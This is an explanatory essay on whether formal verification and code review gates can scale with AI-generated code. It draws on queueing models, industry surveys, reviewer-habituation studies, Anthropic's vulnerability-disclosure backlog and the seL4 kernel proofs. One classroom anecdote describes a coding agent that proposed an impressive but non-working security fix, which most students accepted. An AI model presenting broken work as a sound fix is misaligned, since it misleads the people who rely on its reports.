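# Can strict verification gates stay usable as AI output grows?

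## Strict gates and what it takes for them to keep up

A strict gate is a check that work must pass before anyone uses it. If the check fails or cannot finish, the gate blocks the work. A common example is a compiler that rejects every program with a type error. The most demanding gates use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or design has a stated property for every input the proof covers. Some chip designers, cryptographers and mathematicians use these gates, but they have remained rare because proofs take so much work to write.

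Coding agents, AI systems that write and revise software largely on their own, now produce code faster than people can review it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) proposes verification as a solution. If a machine checks the code against a precise statement of what it must do, people need to review only the statement. Some engineers expect checking that takes less effort, clearer error messages and automatic repair to keep strict gates practical at any volume. Others expect volume, deadlines and competition to make people lower their standards, however good the tools become.

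### A small program at the gate

Take a program that compresses text by counting repeated characters. It turns "aaab" into "3a1b", and a companion program turns that back into "aaab". The specification is the precise statement of what the work must do, and here it fits on one line:

decode(encode(s)) = s, for every text s.

Testing can't establish this because there are infinitely many texts, but a short proof can. The empty text comes back unchanged. Suppose a text s also comes back unchanged, and a character c is added to the front of it. If s begins with a run of c, the encoder raises that run's count by one and the decoder writes one more c. Otherwise, the encoder starts a new run of length one, and the decoder writes c and then s. The longer text comes back unchanged in both cases. Since every text can be built from the empty one by adding characters in this way, every text comes back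 unchanged.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of logic. Its trusted core is called the kernel. Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, is the one that appears most often in current AI work. Suppose an encoder replaces each run of equal characters with the character and a count, and stores the count in a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255. A run of 256 equal characters then gets the count 0, so the whole run disappears when the text is decoded. Ordinary tests could easily miss this. A proof that the encoder is correct fails, because it relies on the claim that each added character raises the count by one, which is false when the count is 255. The checker shows the author, human or AI, which claim remains unproved. The author then changes the encoder to start a new run after 255 and resubmits. This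 cycle of message, change and resubmission is called the repair loop.

A gate can also block a correct program, which is called a false rejection. The repaired encoder would be rejected if its proof had a gap, or if an automatic search for the proof ran out of time. A sound checker never makes the opposite error of accepting work that violates the property being checked. False rejections add to a gate's friction, which is the time, money and attention it takes from the people whose work passes through it.

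A program that copies its input unchanged satisfies the line above but compresses nothing, so a person still has to check the specification itself. The checking that still needs a person's attention after automation is the human remainder, and it can contain serious errors. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of AI agents writing and proving security software, describes a step for deriving cryptographic keys that had its parts transposed and still passed every proof the tool required. Only weaker checks catch defects like that one, such as known test values, tests against other implementations and people reading the specification.

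The arrangement is still attractive because checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. The checker goes through the steps in order and confirms that a rule permits each one, so its work grows roughly with the length of the proof, though some single steps hide long computations. Finding a proof requires searching for those steps. If there are ten plausible moves at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to search but only twenty steps to check. Real search is much more efficient than trying every sequence, but the gap is large enough that an untrusted author can do the finding. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, applies this point to human readers using Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is long and beyond most readers, but the statement is short, and with a checker a person need only confirm that the formal statement means what the theorem means. This is still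 not trivial, and Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

AI safety researchers have based a larger proposal, guaranteed safe AI, on the same idea. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof. When this approach is applied to an AI's outputs, people don't have to establish that the AI is trustworthy, because they use only the programs or plans that come with a proof.

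### The case that gates will keep up

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explains that formal verification stayed on the fringe for decades because, for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them. He cites a verified operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines that took 20 person-years to prove correct. He adds that users bear more of the cost of bugs than developers do.

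He predicts that AI will reverse the comparison. Language models invent things, which is a serious problem in most of their work but nearly harmless here, because the checker rejects an invented proof and the model has to try again. As proofs become easy to produce, the difficulty shifts to the specification, which Kleppmann considers progress because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof. He expected culture, rather than technology, to be the limiting factor soon. When he wrote in December 2025, a specialist still had to guide the AI through a proof. Less than a year later, the agents in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* wrote every theory, proof and line of code. A human stated the intent and reviewed the specifications, which the project then froze so that the agents could not alter them.

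In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, makes the bolder claim that verification stops slowing development and becomes the faster route. In his example, a company that delivers code for new hardware now spends months on testing and qualification. If an AI wrote the code and proved it correct in one pass, those months would shrink to hours. He also argues that writing code by hand was slow enough to force careful design, and that the effort of stating exactly what "correct" means, which he calls "mathematical friction", can do the same.

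For the argument to hold, the checker has to return structured feedback (the current goal, the facts available, what the last step changed), because a bare pass or fail gives an AI nothing to work from. The kernel also has to be small, a few thousand lines, so that people can audit all of it. To reduce the work left to people, De Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct, using it as the specification, and having the AI prove that its fast version behaves identically.

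The drop from months to hours is a forecast by someone with a stake in the tool. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026), written after a conversation with de Moura, reports a smaller piece of evidence. AI agents repeatedly rewrote a verified version of the zlib compression library for speed, Lean rechecked the proof after each change, and nobody had to inspect every new version in detail. The gate did let the work go faster, but this was a favourable case because "decompressing returns the original" is about as clear as specifications get.

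### The case that they will give way

Pessimists point first to the volume of AI output. According to de Moura, Google and Microsoft both report that AI generates 25–30% of their new code. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a widening gap between the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power grows, and the cost of verifying the result, which stays tied to human time. That gap leaves some work cheap to produce but too expensive to verify. Firms deploy it anyway, because each firm keeps the gain and passes much of the risk to others. The supply of competent checkers may also shrink, since people become experts by doing the junior work that AI now takes over.

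In that model, though, humans do the verification, and a proof checker is meant to automate the long part of checking. So how strongly the argument applies to a strict gate depends on how much checking humans still have to do.

Easier checking may also invite more output. Kleppmann welcomes this because people could then verify more software, but it is less welcome for the reviewers. Let c be the human time per submission, and suppose that volume is proportional to c⁻ᵉ, where e measures how strongly authors respond to an easier gate. The reviewers' total load is then proportional to c × c⁻ᵉ, or c¹⁻ᵉ, so easier checking reduces it if e is below one and increases it if e is above one. The logic of proof checking doesn't determine e, which may well differ between a mathematics library and a company's code base.

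The last part of the case predates AI and comes from Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which accidents happen. Management pushes people away from economic failure, and people themselves drift away from the heaviest workload. Together these pressures move behaviour towards the limit of acceptable performance, without anybody deciding to be unsafe.

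In Rasmussen's account, backup defences do not stop the drift and can hide it. When several protections overlap, someone who skips one sees no immediate effect, and under steady cost pressure the protections weaken together. Added safety margins also tend to disappear, because people adapt to them. He found operators' violations of formal rules "quite rational" given their actual workload and timing.

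Rasmussen's evidence comes mainly from disasters, among them Bhopal, Chernobyl and the capsizing of the Zeebrugge ferry. These are cases where organisations drifted, so they don't show how many others faced the same pressure without drifting. A strict gate also differs somewhat from the rules he studied, because an operator can quietly skip a line in a manual but not a gate that blocks. His preferred remedy was to make the boundary of safe operation explicit and visible to the people working near it, and a gate with a good error message comes close to that. But whoever owns the gate can change its settings, and works under the same cost pressure as everyone else.

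### How much load people can carry

Both sides make claims about quantities, so a small model helps. The daily load on the people behind a gate is

load = submissions per day × share needing attention × time for each.

Automatic repair mainly reduces the share of submissions that reach a person, because the repair loop fixes some of them first. Clearer messages and shorter specifications reduce the time a person spends on each submission that remains. The human workload stays level only if the share multiplied by the time falls as fast as volume rises.

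In an example with invented numbers, a gate receives 200 submissions a day. If 20% of them need human review and each review takes 30 minutes, that makes 40 cases and 20 hours of work a day. Four reviewers working eight hours each have 32 hours available, so the gate keeps up easily. If volume then rises fivefold and better tools cut the time per case to a third, the 1,000 submissions produce 200 cases of ten minutes each, or just over 33 hours of work. The reviewers can no longer keep up, even though each review is three times faster, and the backlog grows by more than an hour of work every day. If the tools had also halved the share needing review, the load would have been under 17 hours, less than at the start.

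However, the share and the time are linked, because automation tends to clear the easy cases. Suppose half of the original 40 cases took 10 minutes and half took 50. Removing all the short ones halves the number of cases but cuts the load only from 20 hours to 16.7, because the average time per case rises from 30 minutes to 50.

Tools also have to keep improving as fast as volume grows to hold the human load steady, because even a large one-time improvement only delays overload. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) similarly multiplies volume by time per item to calculate the load on human reviewers in fields such as patent examination. If load grows by 30% a year against fixed capacity, doubling the capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in load postpones it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps much more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles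 the time left. Naito leaves out fields where a machine can establish correctness, but the same arithmetic applies to the part of a strict gate that people must still check because a machine can't.

Trouble starts well before the load reaches capacity. Utilisation is load divided by capacity, and in the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and the team treated as one server, the average time from submission to decision is the handling time multiplied by 1/(1 − utilisation). With the faster tools of the example (20% needing attention, ten minutes each, 32 hours of capacity) the delays look like this:

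| Submissions per day | Load in hours | Utilisation | Delay multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20.0 | 62.5% | 2.7 |
| 800 | 26.7 | 83.3% | 6 |
| 900 | 30.0 | 93.8% | 16 |
| 950 | 31.7 | 99.0% | 96 |
| 1,000 | 33.3 | 104.2% | no limit |

Going from 900 to 950 submissions increases the volume by less than 6% but multiplies the delay by six. Submissions arrive at random, so they sometimes bunch together, and a team near its capacity doesn't have enough slack to clear one bunch before the next arrives.

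*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models human review of AI output and shows that waiting grows with the spread of handling times as well as with their average. In one of its calculations, AI cuts the average human time per task from an hour to 51 minutes, but a few errors escape review and come back as long repairs. As a result, tasks wait longer than under manual work when fewer than about 0.76 arrive per hour. The same could happen at a gate where automation leaves people a small number of very hard cases.

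In practice, queues seldom grow for ever, because reviewers change what they do. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who weighs the risk in each draft against the delay that checking it causes for the rest of the queue. The reviewer examines a draft only if its estimated chance of error exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the cost of reviewer time under congestion, κ the effectiveness of review and K the loss from an escaped error. Congestion raises θ, so even a careful reviewer lets more drafts pass unread. With the values they assume, a shift towards riskier drafts raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%. The people who read specifications for a proof checker also have such a threshold, although the checker's kernel always applies the same rules.

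### When people go round the gate

People who submit work skip a gate when its burden on them exceeds the penalty they expect for skipping it, which is the chance of being held responsible multiplied by the consequences for them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gate takes an engineer two hours per change, and that skipping it carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of trouble as bad as losing 50 hours. The expected penalty is half an hour, so an engineer who considers only the effects on themselves will skip the gate. The harm to users may be a thousand times larger, but the engineer's calculation leaves it out, which is Kleppmann's point about who bears the harm from bugs.

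Some evidence that people do reason this way comes from office security. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. They found that the decision depended on the burdens and benefits to the individual, and concluded that people comply up to a threshold, beyond which compliance wanes. Seventeen interviews are not enough to locate that threshold for a programmer facing a proof checker, but the idea of a budget suggests that a gate that is tolerable on its own can fail because other demands have already used up people's patience.

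Queues affect this condition because waiting is part of the burden a gate imposes. As utilisation nears 100%, that burden rises steeply, while the expected penalty for bypassing the gate stays the same. Each day of waiting is more harmful when a rival ships without a gate. Some gates can't be bypassed, such as a compiler that produces no program when a check fails. In those cases, people put pressure on whoever can change the rules.

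### Forms of loosening

Loosening is any change that lets more work through by demanding less. It differs from going round a gate, which leaves the rules as they were. It can take these forms, with the text encoder as the example:

- A weaker specification: the encoder need only return texts of up to a thousand characters correctly.
- A narrower scope: the gate covers new code and exempts everything written before a certain date.
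- An advisory check: the checker still runs and reports the unproved claim, and the author may ship anyway.
- A waiver: someone with authority admits one particular submission without a proof, perhaps on a promise to supply it later.
- A pass on time-out: a check that cannot finish counts as a success.
- Thinner review: the checker stays the same, while people spend less time on each specification or leave some unread.

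Making a checker faster does not loosen the gate, and neither does making it more precise so that it stops rejecting correct programs while remaining sound. In both cases the standard stays the same. Outsiders can find it hard to tell such improvements from loosening, because a team that drops a troublesome requirement can say it is removing false rejections, and sometimes that will be true.

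## Code review as AI-written changes multiply

Most professional software already passes through a verification gate that relies largely on people. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it, asks for any corrections and approves it before it joins the shared code. Automated tests usually run too, but approval depends on someone's judgement. Code review therefore provides early evidence of how volume affects a gate when people do most of the checking.

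*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests in open-source projects in less than two months. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites an estimate that about 29% of GitHub repositories used AI coding agents by February 2026.

### What developers report

In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey sampled 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). Half said each developer now opens at least 25% more pull requests than before AI tools, and 67% said pull requests have grown larger. Reviews had become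 slower for 38% and faster for 25%. While 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, only 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if people believe code review is a bottleneck. People who choose to answer questions about AI code review may also feel the problem more than most.

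The most quoted numbers come from another vendor, Sonar. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 developers who answered in October 2025 and had all used AI at work in the past year. On average, they estimated that 42% of the code they commit is written by AI or with significant AI help. Sonar reports that 96% don't fully trust AI code to work correctly, which counts everyone who didn't "completely agree" that they trust it. It also reports that only 48% always check such code before committing it, but that counts only those who completely agreed, and another 27% somewhat agreed.

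Other answers suggest that human review is still the norm. In the LeadDev survey, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026), a survey of 500 engineering leaders, found that 57% still had a person review every line. These figures measure how often people review code, but give little indication of how closely. In the LeadDev survey, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-written changes but not every detail, and 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a deeper look.

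JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), based on design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 more professionals, suggests why AI-written code is harder to review than a colleague's. A reviewer knows which parts of the code a colleague understands well and can ask them about anything odd. A language model presents every line with the same apparent confidence, so the reviewer has to read all of it or guess where the risk lies.

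### What the activity records show

Activity logs avoid some of the weaknesses of self-report. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) analyses two years of logs from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, the median wait for a first review was 157% longer and the median time in review was 441.5% longer. These are elapsed times, so they don't show that reviewers read more carefully. The increases resemble the steep delays that the queueing model predicts for a team near its capacity.

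Merges that neither a human nor an AI had reviewed rose by 31.3%. The rise is relative, so a share of 10% would become about 13%. Review queues can easily get longer even as more changes skip review.

The evidence on defects is harder to interpret. Bugs per developer rose by 54%, partly because developers produced more, while bugs per pull request rose by only 28.7%. The average pull request also grew by 51.3%, so bugs per changed line may have fallen by about 15%, although dividing averages from different companies gives only a rough estimate. Incidents in running software are more worrying because they more than tripled per pull request, which larger pull requests alone would not explain. Still, Faros sells engineering analytics, and its comparison can't separate the effect of AI use from other changes at those companies over the same months.

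### Lighter review

When reviewers have more changes than they can handle, the easiest response is to read less. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of agents' pull requests across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, while the time until a review arrived rose about 3.5 times. The pull requests didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period.

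A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the effect tracked each reviewer's experience and hardly depended on the calendar date, so steady improvement in the agents is a less likely explanation. About 65% of reviewers showed the trend. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs an agent does well, in which case some of the extra approvals were deserved. Distinguishing deserved approvals from careless ones would require counting the defects that reviewers let through.

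In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the baseline for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026 in a sample of public GitHub projects. Developers seem to have started by merging agents' work unchecked and then reconsidered.

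Both results can be true, because Agarwal and colleagues counted whether a person reviewed the change at all, while the habituation studies followed the same people over many reviews. More changes may now get a review while each review becomes less thorough. Agarwal and colleagues' data also show that their result depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, against 21.5% of human ones, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as independent, and less if not.

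People who read AI-written code without much suspicion can accept faulty fixes. Christian Kästner, one of the researchers on that study, asked his students to fix a security flaw with a coding agent. The agent proposed an impressive two-step confirmation scheme that didn't work. In LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026), he says about 80% of the students lost points because they believed it. This is a classroom anecdote, and students have less experience than professional reviewers.

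Some firms openly reduce human review. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without it. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review must have a human review their changes until their record improves. The policy applies the gate to fewer changes but raises the expected penalty for skipping a review that matters.

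### AI review of AI-written code

A second response is to have another AI review the code. Estimates of how common this is vary a lot. The figure was 47% in the LeadDev survey, while Faros found AI agents reviewing 25% of pull requests, up from none in its previous dataset. A separate 2026 LeadDev report found 28% of respondents using AI tools for code review, up from 17% a year earlier.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The AI suggestions they adopted increased the code's size and complexity more than the human ones did. People also had 11.8% more rounds of discussion when reviewing AI-written code than when reviewing human-written code.

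Chowdhury and Ferdous found that 45.2% of the 281 agent-written pull requests reviewed only by AI agents were merged, against 68.4% of the 1,176 reviewed only by humans. They conclude that AI reviewers should assist people rather than replace them. The difference in merge rates is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a stricter reviewer would also lower the merge rate. None of the AI reviewers in the data could approve a change alone, so many of those pull requests may have failed because no human took an interest. Their analysis of the review comments is stronger evidence. In 60% of the AI-reviewed changes that authors abandoned, fewer than a third of the comments concerned problems such as crashes, security flaws or poor design, though the comments were classified largely by keyword search.

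*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small experiment in which AI models reviewed five Python functions, each with one planted bug. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much the correct behaviour relied on specialist knowledge. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate. In all five runs, the AI reviewer questioned whether the input was in order, missed the wrong method and declared the code correct. Five functions are too few to estimate a general detection rate, but a reviewer who doesn't know which method the business requires can't see that the code uses the wrong one. A second AI with the same gap won't help, whereas a written specification would supply the missing fact.

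AI review also makes it less clear who is responsible. Kerner reports that when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% of respondents would hold the requester accountable and 14% the approver. Approvers who expect little blame have little reason to slow the queue.

### Limits on who may submit

Open-source projects can also refuse contributions. Volunteers run many of them, and strangers can send in changes with almost no effort.

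Godot, an open-source game engine, had too few qualified reviewers even before AI, a problem its maintainers admit they "successfully ignored" until AI-written submissions made that impossible. Its 2026 policy requires anyone with three or fewer accepted pull requests to get permission before proposing a new feature or a major restructuring. The project bans autonomous agents and substantial AI-written code, allows small aids such as code completion, and requires a human to approve every change.

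Time is only one of the maintainers' reasons. Reviewing is tedious, and they put up with it partly because their feedback trains newcomers who may later become reviewers. When the feedback goes to a machine instead, maintainers lose that reward and the project loses potential reviewers.

Two other projects have gone further, according to a contributor to Manuel's *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a forum discussion about the Mojo programming language. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires someone to vouch for each first-time contributor, bars agents from opening pull requests, and accepts pull requests only for issues it has already agreed to address. tldraw, a drawing tool, has stopped taking outside contributions. The contributor argues that AI has reduced the effort of submitting far more than the effort of reviewing, so projects should make submitting harder. Manuel,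 who began the discussion, wants to make it easier by letting agents open drafts freely, but would require a human author to read each draft before reviewers saw it.

In these cases, pressure made it harder to submit code, while the standard for accepting it stayed the same or rose, so pressure does not always loosen a gate. In terms of the load model, the projects cut the number of submissions instead of the attention each one gets. A company can't do this as easily, because the people overloading its reviewers are its own employees, doing what their managers asked. Rejecting a feature may also cause a company to miss a sales target, which is rarely a risk for an open-source project.

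### Flaws found faster than people fix them

Security reports put a similar load on maintainers, who have to confirm each flaw, write a fix and check it. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by late May, progress was limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and no longer by finding them. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, partly because many reports were recent, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

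The backlog then grew. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that by 2 November, outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. At that date, Anthropic's public ledger showed 5,087 flaws disclosed to maintainers and 217 fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculated that the number of candidates had grown by nearly 12,000 since early September, while the ledger had gained only 15 fixes.

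VulnCheck, a security company, calls this a failure, but most of the 37,966 candidates had never reached a maintainer, so comparing them with the 217 fixes is misleading. The ledger also seems to lag. VulnCheck found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and patch in their own products. The latest count, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) on 30 November, is 629 confirmed patches for the same 5,087 flaws, or about one in eight. The increase from 217 is probably due partly to a different way of counting.

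Anthropic also fell behind in checking possible vulnerabilities. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had triaged only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October. The new service scans projects that ask for it, and VulnCheck objects that it leaves maintainers to validate the results. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low in severity.

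*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time Anthropic waits before publishing a serious flaw from 90 days to 30. A long wait is dangerous when attackers have similar models, but the change gives overloaded maintainers only a third of the time to respond.

The numbers look much better where an organisation fixes its own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, and business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The difference depends more on who has the staff, authority and incentive to act on what they find than on the tools.

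### Whether mechanical gates will loosen too

A pessimist can take these findings as a forecast for strict verification gates, since people who configure proof checkers work under the same pressure. Faros found the same deterioration in companies that had strong engineering practices before AI as in those that didn't, which suggests that such practices offer little protection.

The same strain could instead push work towards mechanical checks. Faros calls stricter review the wrong response, yet it recommends that tools block every pull request until a human or an agent has reviewed it, and that agents pass tests and automated code analysis before a reviewer sees their work. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang, who has long reviewed outside contributions to the machine-learning library PyTorch, advises maintainers to give unknown contributors one chance at their attention and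 to "invest in verifiers" for code that no human needs to understand. This is all advice, and some of it comes from companies with products to sell. None of these studies measures how often teams that read less code add blocking checks to compensate. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users, so most would struggle to tell whether the added checks had made up for the reduced reading.

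Evidence from code review supports pessimism about strict verification gates less than it first appears to. A tired reviewer can skim a change and approve it, leaving the same record as an hour of careful reading would. A proof checker doesn't tire, and nobody can weaken it without making a decision that others can see, so reviewers getting used to approving changes is weak evidence about the checker itself.

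Automating code review can lower the standard if the machine checks less than a human reviewer did. In the LeadDev survey, 11% of respondents said they mostly check that AI-written code runs and passes its tests. They already leave the decision largely to automated tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

Habituation matters most for the people who approve specifications. A specification change usually arrives as a pull request, and a reviewer who has already approved hundreds may read it less closely. Freezing specifications, as in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, limits this risk, but a team whose requirements change every week would still have to read each specification change.

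## Hand-written proofs for the seL4 kernel and Amazon's authorization engine

Code review weakens under load because people have to read the code, whereas a proof checker can check a proof without anyone reading it. But *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) predicted that program verification was "bound to fail" because nobody would ever read the proofs.

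They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it, simplify it and use it in other work. Colleagues also find mistakes this way. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. They thought the proof of even a small program, which can fill dozens of dull pages, would never be read and reused in this way, so people could only believe it blindly or not at all.

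Some of their other objections would hold even if people did read the proofs. Real specifications are long and peculiar (the payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates) and can change daily. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying the original. They also held that a proof adds something only if the program and the specification come from independent sources, since otherwise both can contain the same mistake. Finally, they expected that a programmer with an automatic verifier would keep changing the program and resubmitting it without end, getting "NOT VERIFIED" every time because any large program is imperfect.

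### The replies

The journal printed readers' letters that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Many of the readers were delighted. Richard Hill of the market research company A.C. Nielsen could not recall one case in ten years where a correctness proof would have been useful. Mistakes in specifications had cost him far more than ordinary bugs, and as a user he preferred "a program with two bugs now" to a perfect one next year. Deadlines already worked against strict gates when people wrote all the code.

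The computer scientist Leslie Lamport took the other side, comparing a program that has only passed tests to a geometric claim that someone has only tried out on a few diagrams. The most detailed defence came from W. D. Maurer, who taught verification at George Washington University. Maurer wrote that programmers don't read the machine code a compiler produces because they trust the compiler, and that a verifier could earn the same trust. He expected a careful change to a verified program to require only a slightly larger change to its proof. But he conceded that no proof can establish that a specification is what users want. He also estimated that verifying a two-page program that writes cheques would cost about $10,000, which he knew was not worth paying.

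De Millo and colleagues answered that there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as ordinary testing, only testimonials from the people who did it. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, looked back on the paper with mixed feelings, and a reader replied with later evidence of this kind from CompCert, a C compiler whose middle stages have a machine-checked proof. Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with randomly generated programs, had found bugs in every compiler its developers tried. By early 2011, however, six years of processor time had turned up no wrongly translated code in the development version of CompCert. Lipton still thought his side had been right to ask who proves that the specification is correct.

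Ivan Gavran revisited the 1979 objections in August 2026. According to the summary in Aktagon Signals' *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026), he finds that AI has weakened the claim that automatic verification is out of reach, but that specifications are still hard to get right and reliability still requires more than proofs. He also says the 1979 paper considered only full verification and overlooked the benefits of verifying parts of a system.

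Gavran seems too quick to reject the fear that a "VERIFIED" stamp would lead engineers to neglect other defences. De Millo and colleagues noted that the designers of Euclid, a programming language made for verification, left out special provisions for handling run-time errors on the grounds that verified programs should not have any.

### What the seL4 team proved

seL4 is the verified operating-system kernel whose cost Kleppmann cites. The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides what each program may touch. Using Isabelle, a proof checker, the team proved that seL4's C code does only what an abstract specification allows. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore can't crash or get stuck in an endless loop, even if the programs running on it are malicious.

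The proof has two stages. The first connects the abstract specification to a more detailed, executable one, and the second connects that to the C code. At each stage, the team had to show that every step the lower level can take has a matching step in the upper level, so the lower level can never do anything the upper one forbids.

Most of the labour in the first stage went into invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation. One invariant is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Deleting an object could break this invariant, because a leftover reference could then point to memory that holds something else. The kernel makes only a quick local check before it deletes an object, and the team needed a chain of further invariants to prove that this check is enough.

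Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and the proof covers 7,500 of them. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and programming, while Kleppmann's figure of 20 covers only the proof.

A good part of that went into tools that others could reuse. NICTA (2009), the team's research centre in Australia, counted 12 person-years for verifying the kernel and 10 for the underlying frameworks. It estimated that verifying a second kernel of this kind would take 6 person-years, compared with 4 to 6 for building one by conventional methods. That estimate came from the people who had just built the tools, so newcomers would probably need longer. NICTA also compared its $6 million cost with $87 million for a demanding security certification. The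 larger figure is an estimate based on an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code.

The work uncovered about 460 bugs, whereas testing had found 16. About 160 were in the C code, 150 in the design and 150 in the specification. A proof attempt compares two descriptions of the same system, so it can expose a mistake in either one unless the other shares it.

As Maurer expected, people trust this proof without reading it. But they have to trust Isabelle and understand the specification, which took only about four person-months to write.

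### A small kernel and a growing proof

The team could meet such a strict standard because it kept the verified code small. seL4 is a microkernel, so device drivers, file systems and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. The proof holds whatever those programs do, so nobody has to verify them to know that the kernel works correctly. But the proof doesn't cover the programs themselves, so a bug in a file system can still lose a user's files.

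The first proof of the kernel left out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the system up, and it assumed that the compiler and hardware were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that the compiled binary behaves as the C code does and that the kernel enforces its rules on access and information flow. The team also verified a faster route for messages between programs. They had a fast version of this code in 2009 but kept it out of the verified kernel at first, although people judge microkernels mainly by messaging speed.

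The gate became stricter over the years, the opposite of the drift Rasmussen would predict. But the project faced few of the pressures he described, because it was a research effort whose purpose was verification, and no sales team was waiting for the fast path.

The design also had to change to suit the proof. The first stage led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half to fix bugs and the rest to make the proof easier. The proof writers could ask the designers to rearrange the kernel, and the designers could explain how each change would affect its speed. A team that receives finished code from elsewhere can't work with the designers in this way.

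### How proof length grows with the specification

Whether such costs are bearable at higher volume depends on how they grow. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, looked for a way to predict the length of a proof before anybody writes it. They examined seL4 and the two largest software verification projects in a public archive of proofs, which together contain 15,018 lemmas and about 215,000 lines of proof. A lemma is an intermediate result that later steps rely on. The length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proves:

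proof length ≈ k × (statement size)²

The constant k has to be estimated from the data. A statement twice as long needs about four times as much proof, and one five times as long needs about 25 times as much.

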